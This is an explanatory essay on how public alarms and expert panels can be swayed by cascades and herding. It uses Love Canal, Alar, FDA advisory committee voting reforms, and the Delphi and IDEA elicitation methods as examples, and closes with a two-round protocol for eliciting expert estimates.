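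A defender of the evacuation can reply that waste had reached people's basements and that officials in 1980 could not have known what samples would show in 1982. The order to move 700 families cost at least $3 million, and the federal government later contributed $15 million towards new homes. Even a modest chance of serious illness could have justified spending that much. It would not have justified $13.6 billion, but that money was also for other sites, and evidence that Love Canal was safe would not show that the other sites were safe.

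The health studies may also have been too small to detect moderate harm. Suppose 3,000 residents would normally have three cases of some cancer in a decade, and the canal doubled the expected number to six. If researchers treated seven or more cases as a warning, they would miss the doubling about 61 percent of the time. Finding no abnormal trend is therefore good evidence against a disaster but only weak evidence against a small increase in risk.

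The method for tracing citations also applies to Kuran and Sunstein. They cite a booklet on "unfounded health scares" for the follow-up studies rather than the studies themselves, and they rely heavily on one book, Aaron Wildavsky's *But Is It True?*, for both their main cases. They also wrote only about twenty years after the evacuation, and some cancers take decades to appear. A judge should therefore read the original studies and any later follow-up of the residents before accepting their conclusion.

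### The Alar scare

Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their appearance. About one percent of it was UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year animal study. Moderate doses of Alar had not increased tumours in rats and mice, but high doses of UDMH had.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used these early results to estimate that Alar would give cancer to between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children, about one in 4,200 of those exposed. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The group had planned for people to hear its message from many outlets within a short time, and celebrities including Meryl Streep joined the campaign.

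The EPA's estimate of the risk was far lower, but by the time the agency announced it, demand for apples had collapsed and many schools had stopped serving them. Uniroyal ended domestic sales of Alar that year, apparently to avoid a legal fight over its approval. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months.

The table applies each estimate to 20 million children, roughly the number implied by the lower of the campaigners' totals.

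| Estimate | Risk to each exposed child | Cancers among 20 million children |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners, 1989 | 1 in 4,200 | 4,760 |
| EPA, 1989 | 1 in 111,000 | 180 |
| EPA, later analyses | 1 in 250,000 | 80 |

Kuran and Sunstein see the episode as an availability cascade set off by a dubious estimate. They add that a United Nations panel thought even the EPA's last figure was too high and concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. But they also cite a 1998 article by David Rall and Philip Landrigan, who argued that solid science had supported the action against Alar. Eighty childhood cancers would be a lot of harm to accept for better-looking apples, especially since growers soon found substitutes.

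That argument is incomplete without the risks of the alternatives. If apples cost more, children may eat less fruit, and the substitutes may have dangers of their own. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What?* that any precaution creates hazards, so people who think they are choosing the safe option may have noticed only one of the risks.

It is also unclear how much of the scare was a cascade. A single broadcast reached a huge audience at once, and many parents may have stopped buying apples without knowing what other parents thought. Even a parent who doubted the report could reasonably have done so, because switching to pears for a few weeks is easy. The fall in sales therefore does not show how many people believed the campaigners' figure.

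### When alarm is justified, and when calm is not

Kuran and Sunstein say they chose their cases because the data illustrated their argument well, so the cases show that a cascade can produce a false alarm, but not how often it does. Their list of availability cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights and the campaign against smoking, and they accept that campaigners sometimes have to use these methods to overcome public apathy. If repetition, activists and silent doubters accompany real dangers as often as imaginary ones, they have a likelihood ratio of one, which means that seeing them doesn't help you tell whether a danger is real.

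The public may also care about more than the number of deaths. People may reasonably object more to a risk that a company imposes on their children than to an equal risk they choose for themselves. Kuran and Sunstein agree that such values should influence policy, provided that people have the facts right. A poll in which people rank waste sites above a deadlier danger therefore doesn't prove them mistaken. An observer would have to ask them how many deaths they think each danger causes.

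The same mechanism can make people too calm. Suppose most residents of a town worry about a factory, but the editor of the local paper ridicules anyone who says so. A doctor who has noticed unusual illnesses keeps quiet to protect her career, and newcomers hear no complaints and conclude that the air is clean. Kuran and Sunstein describe how this can happen with rape on a university campus. If people treat women who report it as liars, fewer women report it, the campus seems safer than it is, and the next woman is even less likely to be believed.

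A lack of public concern is therefore no better evidence of safety than public alarm is of danger. If workers fear dismissal for raising a problem, few are likely to complain whether or not the problem exists.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Kuran and Sunstein want independent scientists to review alarming claims before governments act on them. Such a review would have helped with the chromosome study, which made the front page before anyone had reviewed it. The governor's panel at Love Canal did review the evidence, but its findings changed little because the fear was already established. To be useful, a review has to come early, and the public has to trust the reviewers. Kuran and Sunstein suggest keeping reviewers anonymous, since scientists can also be afraid to contradict a popular view. They acknowledge that experts can be biased or overconfident.

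They also recommend cost-benefit analysis, which compares a measure's benefits with its expense and any harm it would do. It can reveal side effects that a frightened public overlooks. When American regulators considered making young children use their own safety seats on planes, analysts found that the rule would lead to more deaths because some families would drive instead. The method can also favour action, and it strongly supported removing lead from petrol.

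However, the result depends on the risk estimate. Suppose that banning Alar would cost $1 billion and that preventing a cancer is worth $5 million. The ban's benefits would be about $24 billion under the campaigners' estimate, but only $400 million under the EPA's last estimate. The ban would therefore be worth its cost under the first estimate but not the second, and deciding between them requires better measurements.

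A more troubling proposal is to let producers sue people who knowingly spread false claims about their products, as twelve American states allowed for perishable food by 1999. Such laws could discourage deliberate scares, but people with honest doubts might also stay silent, because even an unsuccessful lawsuit is expensive. Kuran and Sunstein admit this danger and say there is too little experience to judge the laws. Anyone weighing public statements about a product should check whether its critics risk being sued.

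Their proposal for a public website that compares risks is less likely to silence anyone. The website would set out both sides of a scientific dispute and publish anonymous surveys beside ones in which people gave their names. The Saudi experiments suggest that information about private opinion can change what people do, at least when most of them already agree.

### What a judge should collect

Someone assessing a public alarm can start by listing each claim with its date and the source it relied on. The dates show the order in which people spoke, and whether officials had new data when they acted or were responding to public pressure.

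She should then separate new measurements from repetition. At Love Canal, the measurements included the basement tests, the illness and chromosome studies, and the samples the EPA reported on in 1982. The documentaries and protests added no evidence about the chemicals, and the emergency declarations count as new evidence only if officials had data nobody else had published. She should judge each measurement, including those that found nothing, by its quality and ask how large a danger it could have missed.

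Finally, she should compare what people say publicly with what they say privately. Suppose 200 toxicologists answer a survey about whether a chemical is dangerous, and a random half must sign their answers. If 80 percent of those who sign say yes but only 45 percent of those who answer anonymously do, social pressure is probably inflating the alarm. If the percentages are the other way round, the toxicologists are more worried than they admit. In either case the anonymous answers are the better guide to what the toxicologists believe, but she still has to find out how many of them have studied the chemical themselves.

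## Choosing between a speaking order and a simultaneous vote

The chair of an expert panel can decide who speaks when, whereas someone assessing a public alarm has to work with statements people have already made. An old way to keep senior members from swaying the rest is to let juniors go first. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, the lesser judges sat at the sides and gave their opinions first in capital cases. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) quotes the reason given in the Talmud, a verse interpreted there as forbidding a judge to speak against the chief. Once the chief had spoken, a junior who disagreed could only break that rule or hide his opinion. Naval courts-martial also traditionally voted from the lowest rank up.

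Voting from the most junior member up gives little protection against a cascade if the senior members have already given their opinions. Justices of the US Supreme Court used to discuss a case from the most senior down and then vote from the most junior up. In more recent practice, each justice's opening comments usually reveal her vote, so the justices in effect vote in order of seniority.

### Why no speaking order is always best

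Ottaviani and Sørensen studied experts who differ in accuracy and care only about appearing competent. If their errors are independent, each expert reveals her evidence only when it outweighs what earlier speakers have revealed.

The table applies this to three panels of doctors and shows how often the chair reaches the right answer. Yes and no are equally likely at the start, undecided doctors follow their own records, and the chair knows how accurate each doctor is.

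| Panel | Juniors first | Seniors first | Simultaneous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two juniors (65%), one senior (70%) | 74% | 70% | 74% |
| Two juniors (60%), two seniors (68%) | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| Two juniors (59%), two seniors (68%) | 72% | 72% | 72% |

On the first panel, neither junior has strong enough evidence to contradict the senior once he has spoken, so if he speaks first, the panel is only as accurate as he is. If the juniors speak first, both reveal their evidence, and the senior decides the matter when they disagree.

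On the second panel, both juniors are wrong 16 percent of the time, and their agreement then puts the odds at 2.25 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. A senior's contrary records have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.1, so the first senior goes along with the juniors, and so does the second. The two seniors' combined evidence would have been strong enough to reverse the answer.

The third panel does better than the second under the junior-first rule because its juniors are slightly worse. Their agreement creates odds of only 2.07 to 1, which a senior can overturn. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that more able experts can make herding worse in this way, and that with five or more experts of nearly equal ability, no speaking order reveals all the relevant information. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a master's thesis on panels of two, concludes that senior-first generally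 beats junior-first, and that letting the experts choose when to speak beats both.

The simultaneous vote matches the better order in every row because each doctor votes before anyone else's answer can outweigh her own evidence. It loses this advantage if the doctors already lean one way. Suppose shared evidence makes yes 70 percent likely. In a simultaneous vote, juniors who are right 65 percent of the time will all vote yes, whatever their records show. If a senior who is right 72 percent of the time speaks first and says no, the probability of yes falls to 48 percent, and the next junior can then answer according to her own records.

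### When voters care only about the group's decision

Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, studied voters who want the group to decide correctly and do not mind whether their own votes prove right. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only her own way of voting. They proved that if the two options and the voters are symmetric, any simultaneous-vote equilibrium in which everyone uses her evidence in the same way is also an equilibrium when people vote in turn.

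Suppose three doctors vote in turn and the majority decides. Each has records that are right 60 percent of the time. The second doctor has heard a yes, but her records point to no. Her vote will affect the result only if the third doctor votes no. In that case the other two sets of records cancel out, so she should follow her own. The first doctor can reason the same way, because her vote matters only if the other two disagree. All three can therefore vote as they would in a secret ballot.

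If the first two doctors agree, the third cannot change the result and may join them. If she always joins them, 52 percent of votes are unanimous, compared with 28 percent when the doctors vote separately. The panel is right 65 percent of the time either way, so more frequent unanimity does not prove that a speaking order has made a panel's decisions worse.

The result is less reassuring for a panel that only gives advice, because the recipient may consider the size of the majority. The extra yes then affects how much confidence people place in the decision. Sequential votes also have other equilibria, so members may not vote this way even if they could.

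### The 2007 reform of American drug panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs and medical devices may be sold in the country, and it asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult cases. At a typical day-long meeting, the company and FDA staff present evidence. Committee members question the presenters, discuss the evidence, and then vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe. Their advice is not binding, but the FDA follows 97 percent of unanimous recommendations and 82 percent of majority ones, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*.

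Until the end of July 2007, members voted aloud in turn. The chair chose someone to start, and each member gave their name, vote and any explanation before the next one spoke. When a committee considered the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the first voter said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

Members of FDA advisory committees now vote at the same time. They raised their hands at first and later pressed electronic buttons. After the vote, each member's name and vote go on the public record, and members can explain their choices. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) says that early votes might influence later ones, perhaps unconsciously, and that a passionate audience might add to the pressure. Remarks during a vote could also change how later voters understood the question. The agency rejected secret ballots because it wanted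 to know which expert held which opinion.

The reform also ended conditional votes, because members now voted by hand or button instead of aloud. For *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, Urfalino and Costa (2010) read transcripts of 38 votes from the two and a half years before the reform and found that members voting aloud sometimes answered a different question from the one they were asked. In 2005, a panel voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return to the market, but four of the yes votes came with conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Without those four, the count would have been 15 to 13 against.

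The transcripts also contain a few open cases of influence. In 2003, a member of a panel on the lung drug Ariflo said everyone should really answer no, but voted yes, subject to follow-up studies, "to go along with what I have heard here so far". In 2001, the last voter on another panel remarked that the count stood at 5 to 2, so his vote would not change the result.

### Why half the members might follow but few votes change

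Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs between 1996 and 2014. In their model, some members rely only on their own assessment, while others also consider earlier votes. The votes cast after the reform show how members behave when they cannot see one another's choices. The order of the votes cast before the reform then helps to show how many members were willing to follow others.

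They estimated that 48 percent of members took account of earlier votes, or 52 percent assuming that those members mistook followers' votes for independent judgements. But only about 9 percent of sequential votes were "herd votes", where the member would have voted the other way if she had not seen the earlier votes.

Both estimates can be true because members who take account of earlier votes often vote as they would have anyway. Out of 100 votes, about 48 come from such members, and the earlier votes change about 9 of those and leave the other 39 the same. Some of these members vote first or early, when there is little to follow. Others already agree with the majority, which is common because members' private assessments are right about 80 percent of the time. Others disagree so strongly that the earlier votes do not sway them.

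A few changed votes can make a large difference to whether a panel is unanimous. If 9 percent of votes change on a panel of ten, that is about one vote, which may be the only dissent. In simulations where yes and no began almost equally likely, panels were unanimous 25 percent of the time when they voted sequentially and 9 percent of the time when they voted simultaneously. They also reached the right answer more often when they voted simultaneously, especially if members had poor information.

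About half the members used only their own assessments, so these committees were not in a full cascade and even late votes contained some evidence. Among temporary members, 55 percent took account of earlier votes, compared with 38 percent of standing members. However, the model leaves out the discussion before the vote. If members in the earlier period had already persuaded one another, the estimate of herding could include some of that agreement.

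### What changed in the discussion

The study in *Management Science* examined 1,091 questions from 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. About 45 percent of votes were unanimous before the reform and 26 percent after it. After adjusting for the product, the question and the committee's membership, the study estimated a smaller fall, from 44.5 to 32.1 percent.

According to the study, members may have asked one another more questions because they could no longer learn from earlier votes. A cardiologist has less need to question a statistician during the discussion if she will hear his vote and reasons before giving her own, but in a simultaneous vote she has to ask him beforehand.

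To measure how widely each discussion ranged, the researchers used software that represents words as points in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. A transcript whose words are more spread out covers more varied subjects. After the reform, this spread increased by an average of about 3 percent in each dimension. Members also addressed more of their questions to one another, and their shares of the talking time became more equal.

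Broader discussion accounted for 52.5 percent of the adjusted fall in unanimity. The remaining fall could not be distinguished from zero, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large effect from ending vote herding. The 52.5 percent estimate also assumes that nothing else both broadened the discussion and divided the members. A harder case could do both, if the adjustments did not fully capture its difficulty.

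Urfalino and Costa compared the 38 votes before the reform with 83 later ones and found a smaller fall in unanimity, from 45 to 36 percent. The share of votes with at least a three-quarters majority, including unanimous ones, hardly changed, from 69 to 71 percent. Abstentions rose from 0.5 to 4.1 percent of individual votes, perhaps because members could no longer express doubt with a qualified yes. The reform seems to have revealed small minorities more often than it created deep divisions.

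Members who vote simultaneously do not judge independently, since they have read the same briefing papers and seen the same presentations. If eleven members each had separate evidence that was right 80 percent of the time, they would all be right, and so agree, only about 9 percent of the time. More than a quarter of votes are still unanimous, which suggests that members share much of their evidence.

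### Did the committees give better advice?

FDA-approved drugs that committees had recommended after the reform had fewer problems later. The table shows the raw figures from *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. A boxed warning is the most serious safety warning the FDA places on a drug's label.

| Later event | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
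| First boxed warning added after approval | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 72 percent of the drugs they evaluated after the reform, up from 67 percent before it, so they had not simply become more cautious. The study could not show whether they had become more or less likely to reject good drugs, because rejected drugs rarely reach the market.

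The evidence on withdrawals is weak. If the chance of withdrawal had been the same in both periods, six or more of the 11 withdrawals would still have come from the earlier group about one time in ten. Later drugs had also been on sale for less time, so problems had less opportunity to appear. When the researchers allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant.

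Even that fall may reflect a change at the FDA. The agency gave 39 percent of the drugs in the earlier group a boxed warning at approval, compared with 53 percent in the later group. A drug that starts with a warning cannot receive its first one later. The committees may have become better at identifying risks, or the agency may have become quicker to warn about them. Merck had withdrawn Vioxx in 2004, and critics had accused the FDA of neglecting safety, so the agency had good reason to be more careful.

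### What a before-and-after comparison can show

All the committees switched at once, so none kept the old procedure for comparison. A before-and-after study can show that voting and discussion changed around 2007, but other changes in the same period, such as the FDA's tighter rules on conflicts of interest, could also have contributed.

The *Management Science* study reduced this problem by comparing only the three years on each side of the reform. It also compared meetings with the same chair, and meetings where at least three-quarters of the members had served in both periods. The main results held. These checks make a slow change in membership or public attitudes a less likely explanation, but they cannot rule out another sudden change in 2007. They also cannot separate the effect of ending sequential voting from the effect of ending voting aloud, because the reform ended both.

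A stronger test would randomly assign committees to each procedure, or switch them at different times. The FDA could also have asked members to write down a vote before hearing the others. Any difference between the written and spoken votes would have directly measured how much hearing the others influenced them.

### Late speakers who disagreed

In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, Broniatowski and Magee studied meetings from 1997 to 2005 in which the FDA's panel for heart and circulatory devices had a divided vote. Members whose seats meant they spoke later in the discussion were more likely to end up in the minority. This is the opposite of the pattern expected in a cascade, where dissent should come early.

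The pattern held when members voted in turn and when they voted simultaneously, which this panel sometimes did before 2007. The order of voting cannot explain the pattern in the simultaneous votes. The first speakers may have set the terms of the discussion and won others over, or staff may have seated certain kinds of member at the far end of the table. Late speakers may also have had strong contrary evidence, as some theories of herding predict.

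This finding counts against a simple cascade, but it covers only one panel and leaves out unanimous votes, where any herding would have been most complete. On the drug committees, Newham and Midjord found no link between seating order and observable characteristics such as education or standing membership. In their data, later voters in a sequential vote were, if anything, slightly more likely to match the person before them. The two studies may differ because device and drug panels work differently. For a chair, the device study is a warning that a simultaneous vote cannot undo the influence of whoever spoke first in the discussion.

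### What discussion contributes

A chair could prevent that influence by cancelling the discussion, but members might then miss useful information. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) studied FDA committee meetings between 2007 and 2020. In their model, members question company and FDA representatives and learn from the answers. After each answer, members can ask for more information or move to a vote. Asking takes time, and a member may worry that new information will turn her colleagues against the outcome she prefers.

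The researchers used software to convert the presenters' answers into evidence for or against approval, then estimated how often each committee would make the correct recommendation. The estimates exceeded 80 percent for seven of the fifteen committees and fell below 50 percent for four. Halving or eliminating the discussion generally made recommendations much less accurate. Changing the members or making it easier to end the discussion had mixed effects.

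Most committees behaved as if everyone had to agree before discussion could stop, which makes it hard for a majority to silence a dissenter. This is some evidence that discussion can improve advice even if it makes members' votes less independent. However, the model assumes that members have no private information, so it measures only what they learn from presenters and can't show whether they also learn from one another or whether one forceful member can mislead the rest. The accuracy figures also depend on the model rather than on how the drugs later performed.

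### How the committees vote in 2026

The FDA's 2008 guidance recommends simultaneous voting. *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents* still listed the guidance in June 2026, and the FDA classed it as final. It is not binding, so a committee could use another method.

Recent debate has been more about whether committees should vote at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, had suggested that some meetings did not need a vote. Of 30 current and former members the federation interviewed in 2024, 87 percent rated voting as very important. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that other officials defended votes because they make a committee's view clear.

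The FDA has also consulted its committees less often, so better voting rules can improve fewer of its decisions on drugs. According to the federation, 55 percent of the drugs the FDA approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with 6 percent in 2021.

### The choices for a chair

If members must give their views in turn, the chair can call on juniors first when their combined evidence could outweigh that of the most senior member. She might start with the seniors if there are several of them and they could hold back their own views after hearing the juniors agree. Usually she will not know how accurate each member is well enough to choose between these orders. A random order avoids favouring anyone and makes it possible to check later whether order affected the answers, but the best-informed person may then speak too late to correct a misunderstanding. The person who opens the discussion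 can summarise the evidence and raise questions without saying how she will vote.

The chair also decides whether members vote before or after discussion. Votes cast before discussion show what members thought separately, but they may contain errors that a colleague could have corrected. Votes cast afterwards draw on more information, but members may already have influenced one another. The chair can also collect written judgements first and hold a simultaneous vote after the discussion. This lets her see whether new arguments changed members' minds, but it takes longer, and some members may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down. She can also collect answers anonymously or over several rounds.

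Whatever voting method the chair uses, nobody should see a vote before all the votes are in. A show of hands is quick, but members can look around before raising theirs. Written or electronic votes avoid this. When there are several questions, announcing the first result shows members where their colleagues stand before the second vote. The chair can collect all the votes before announcing any results, unless a later question depends on the answer to an earlier one. Members who vote again on a reworded question have also seen an earlier result, so it helps to agree on the wording before the first vote.

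Members should share evidence and reasons before voting, because an argument raised after the vote cannot inform it. Urfalino and Costa distinguish these reasons from the judgement each member should reach for herself. In practice, a member's reasons often reveal which way she leans, so the chair can ask everyone for the strongest evidence on both sides. This may give a weak case more attention than it deserves.

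After the vote, members can explain their choices and state any reservations. The person receiving the advice then learns what a yes or no meant, and the explanations can't influence anyone else's vote. However, members may defend an answer they were unsure about, or give reasons that had little to do with their decision. If their names are public, they may also vote with the majority they expect.

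## Collecting opinions anonymously and in rounds

Even in a simultaneous vote, members may side with the majority they expect if their names go on the record. Anonymity removes this pressure to conform because nobody can connect a member with her answer. But people also follow a majority because earlier answers contain information, and the only way to prevent that is to hide the answers until everyone has given one.

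If the hospital's doctors voted in turn on a web page that showed the running count without names, a cascade would start at the same point as in a spoken vote, although nobody would have a reputation to protect.

In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt measured how much a running count of earlier answers can reduce a group's accuracy. In a laboratory, people in groups of about twelve took turns answering questions with two possible answers, such as which of two shapes was larger. Some groups saw how many earlier participants had chosen each answer, and others did not. On questions that most people got right on their own, the majority was correct in 179 of 200 cases without the count and 160 of 200 with it.

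Individual answers were more accurate with the count, but majorities were wrong more often. The same happens on the hospital panel, where following the others makes each doctor slightly more accurate but the majority much less accurate.

Frey and van de Rijt found that online groups of 100 eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities persisted on hard ones. Seeing the count of earlier answers helped, however, on questions that most people got wrong on their own. The majority was right on 30 percent of these questions with the count and only 9 percent without it. Collecting answers separately keeps people from copying each other's mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make independently.

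### The Delphi method

In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, kept experts anonymous and had them give their first answers separately. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after several questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody could compare these figures with a true answer, so the narrower range did not show that the estimates had become more accurate.

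In the Delphi method, each expert first answers a questionnaire alone. The organiser then reports the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, without names, and the experts revise their estimates. The version in Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, uses four questionnaires and invites anyone outside this range to defend or reconsider their answer. This brings out unusual evidence, but it also makes dissent more work than agreement, because experts near the median don't have to explain their answers.

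The result is the median of the final answers, so the experts do not need to agree. The organiser should fix the number of rounds in advance. If she continues until the answers converge, she will get agreement even if the experts have learned nothing.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested the procedure on students, who estimated figures such as the number of telephones in Africa. Of 220 group medians, 89 became more accurate after feedback, 51 became less accurate and 80 stayed the same. The improvements were mostly small, and Dalkey concluded that accuracy had not risen in proportion to the narrowing of the spread of estimates.

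The improvement came partly because students who kept their first answers had tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose two people who know a subject say 100 and keep to it, while two who are guessing say 200 and then move to the group's average of 150. The new average is 125, closer to the better-informed answer, even though nobody has supplied a new fact.

Rounds after the second may add little. In one of Dalkey's experiments, the answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds, and the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale of 100.

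Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended more rigorous questionnaires. Dalkey's experiments partly address this criticism, because they used questions with known answers and some had control groups. But they tested students on almanac facts, which is a poor substitute for testing specialists on predictions of uncertain events. His evidence that Delphi beats open discussion is also weak. In one comparison, the questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 of 20 questions, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

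### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") keeps Delphi's private answers but lets the experts talk between rounds. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. The experts clarify what the questions mean, study them and give private estimates. They then see how their estimates compare with the others', and a facilitator helps them question one another's evidence and reasoning. Finally, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, not to reach a consensus.

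To estimate the probability of a single event, the organiser asks experts for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess. This order makes experts consider evidence on both sides before they settle on a number. For a quantity, such as the size of an animal population, experts also say how sure they are that the true value lies within their range. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background material until after the first round, so that experts begin with their own sources.

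The two methods have produced different evidence about whether sharing reasons improves accuracy. Dalkey found no improvement when written reasons were collected and sent to the group. Hemming and colleagues cite results from a forecasting tournament, begun by an American intelligence research agency in 2011, as evidence that a discussion stage does improve accuracy. This may be because Dalkey's students had few relevant facts to exchange, whereas specialists often have different data or understand a question differently. The researchers who reported the tournament results also helped to develop IDEA, so independent tests would be more convincing.

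### How to read the second round

Suppose five experts privately estimate the probability that a drug prevents migraine. They then see some of the others' numbers, but no reasons or data, and each moves her estimate halfway towards the average of what she has seen. The table shows the results if they all see the group's average, and if the first four see only expert E's answer while E sees the average of theirs.

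| | First round | Everyone sees the group's average | The others see only E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Expert B | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| Expert C | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Expert D | 70% | 65% | 80% |
| Expert E | 90% | 75% | 71% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 71% |
| Highest minus lowest | 60 points | 30 points | 20 points |

When the experts all see the average, the range of their estimates halves, but they have no more evidence about the drug than before. Someone who saw only the second round might think the experts had nearly settled the question. If she trusts the average, she should still give the drug a 60 percent chance, but with no more confidence than the first round would have justified.

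The individual experts do improve on average. If the error is the squared distance from the truth, with probabilities written as fractions, their average error falls from 0.20 to 0.17 if the drug works. The error of the group's average stays at 0.16. This follows from an identity:

error of the average = average individual error − variance of the estimates

The variance falls from 0.04 to 0.01, which exactly offsets the improvement in individual accuracy. The members of a group can therefore agree more and become more accurate individually without the group giving better advice.

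In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the police had recorded in 2006. Each student sat alone, gave five estimates for every question and was paid for accurate ones. Between estimates, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

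Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of the students' estimates but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range, so an observer starting from the middle estimate had to go about one estimate further out on each side to include it. The students nevertheless became more confident than those who had not seen other people's answers.

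Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* that exchanging estimates can help a group. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in food, and randomly assigned them to a control group, to decentralised networks in which everyone had the same number of contacts, or to centralised networks in which a few people had far more influence than the rest. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, exchange made group estimates more accurate in the decentralised networks and less accurate in the centralised ones.

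The last column of the table shows why centralisation is risky. The average rises from 60 to 71 percent only because everyone saw the most optimistic expert's estimate. If they had seen only expert A's estimate, the average would have fallen to 49 percent. A panel can become centralised unintentionally, for example if all its members have read the same well-known colleague's forecast.

Lorenz and colleagues also used groups in which everyone had equal influence, so the network cannot explain the whole difference. The distribution of the first estimates matters too. The students' average estimate of Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, because a few guesses were enormous. The true figure was 184, and half of the students guessed 130 or less. Seeing this average pulled low guesses upwards, and Lorenz and colleagues think this explains why error fell slightly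 when students saw only the average. On other questions, seeing the average could have pulled guesses away from the truth.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a network depends on how the first estimates are distributed. An organiser rarely knows this distribution in advance, and without the true answer she cannot tell whether the network will move the group towards it or away from it. This is a good reason to keep the first round of separate answers. Frey and van de Rijt's groups had no such round, so nothing limited the influence of an early mistake.

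Dalkey also found that, for the same spread of answers, the group's error tended to be larger in the second round than in the first, so a narrow range in the second round is weaker evidence of accuracy. Even the first-round spread can make experts look more certain than they are. When Dalkey asked students for ranges as well as best guesses, the combined range was on average three times as wide as the spread of the best guesses.

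### A protocol for two rounds

An organiser can use the following procedure for a question with a clear answer, such as whether a drug will pass its next trial.

1. Each expert writes down her lowest plausible probability, her highest and her best guess, without seeing anyone else's. She adds her reasons and sources, says which of them she has examined herself, and describes a result that would change her mind. The organiser records the date and locks the answer.
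2. The organiser sends everyone a list of the reasons on both sides, without names, probabilities or the number of experts who gave each reason. If four experts mention the same trial, it appears once. Experts can send questions about the evidence through the organiser, who circulates the replies.
3. Each expert privately revises her estimate or leaves it alone. If she changes it, she says which piece of evidence or argument changed her mind.
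4. The organiser publishes both rounds in full, using a code for each expert so that readers can see who moved and why. She also publishes the original reasons, edited only to protect identities, so that readers can check whether her list was fair.

The first round shows what the experts thought before they could influence one another through the panel, although they may already have shared sources. The second round gives the better estimate if someone contributed good evidence that the others had missed. But if all five experts change their estimates because of one person's data, the five changes count as one piece of evidence.

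Unlike Delphi and IDEA, this procedure hides the group's numbers between rounds, and none of these experiments tested that exact combination. Hiding the numbers loses some of the benefit that Dalkey found when uninformed people moved towards the median. Agranov and colleagues also found that seeing other people's guesses can help people correct their mistakes in reading the evidence. An organiser who wants these benefits can show the distribution of answers after the second round and collect a third set, labelled so that readers can separate changes caused by arguments from changes caused by the numbers.

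### Costs, and when to talk first

Anonymity makes experts harder to hold to account because it hides who held which opinion, which was the FDA's reason for rejecting secret ballots. Giving each expert a permanent code partly solves this, because the organiser can score each expert's forecasts over several panels without naming anyone. Hemming and colleagues report that past performance on similar questions helped identify the most valuable experts. Codes offer little protection on a small panel if colleagues can recognise someone's data or favourite argument. An organiser who plans to reveal names later should say so at the start, and should then expect some experts to protect their reputations.

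Anonymity may also reduce effort. Dalkey valued Delphi's shared responsibility because it made experts less inhibited, but an expert who shares responsibility for a bad answer also has less reason to work hard on it. Asking for sources makes careless answers easier to spot. Organisers could also pay for accuracy, but *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* found that rewards for individual accuracy made people conform more and groups less accurate, while rewards for the group's accuracy preserved more variety. An organiser who pays for individual accuracy could therefore limit payment to the first round.

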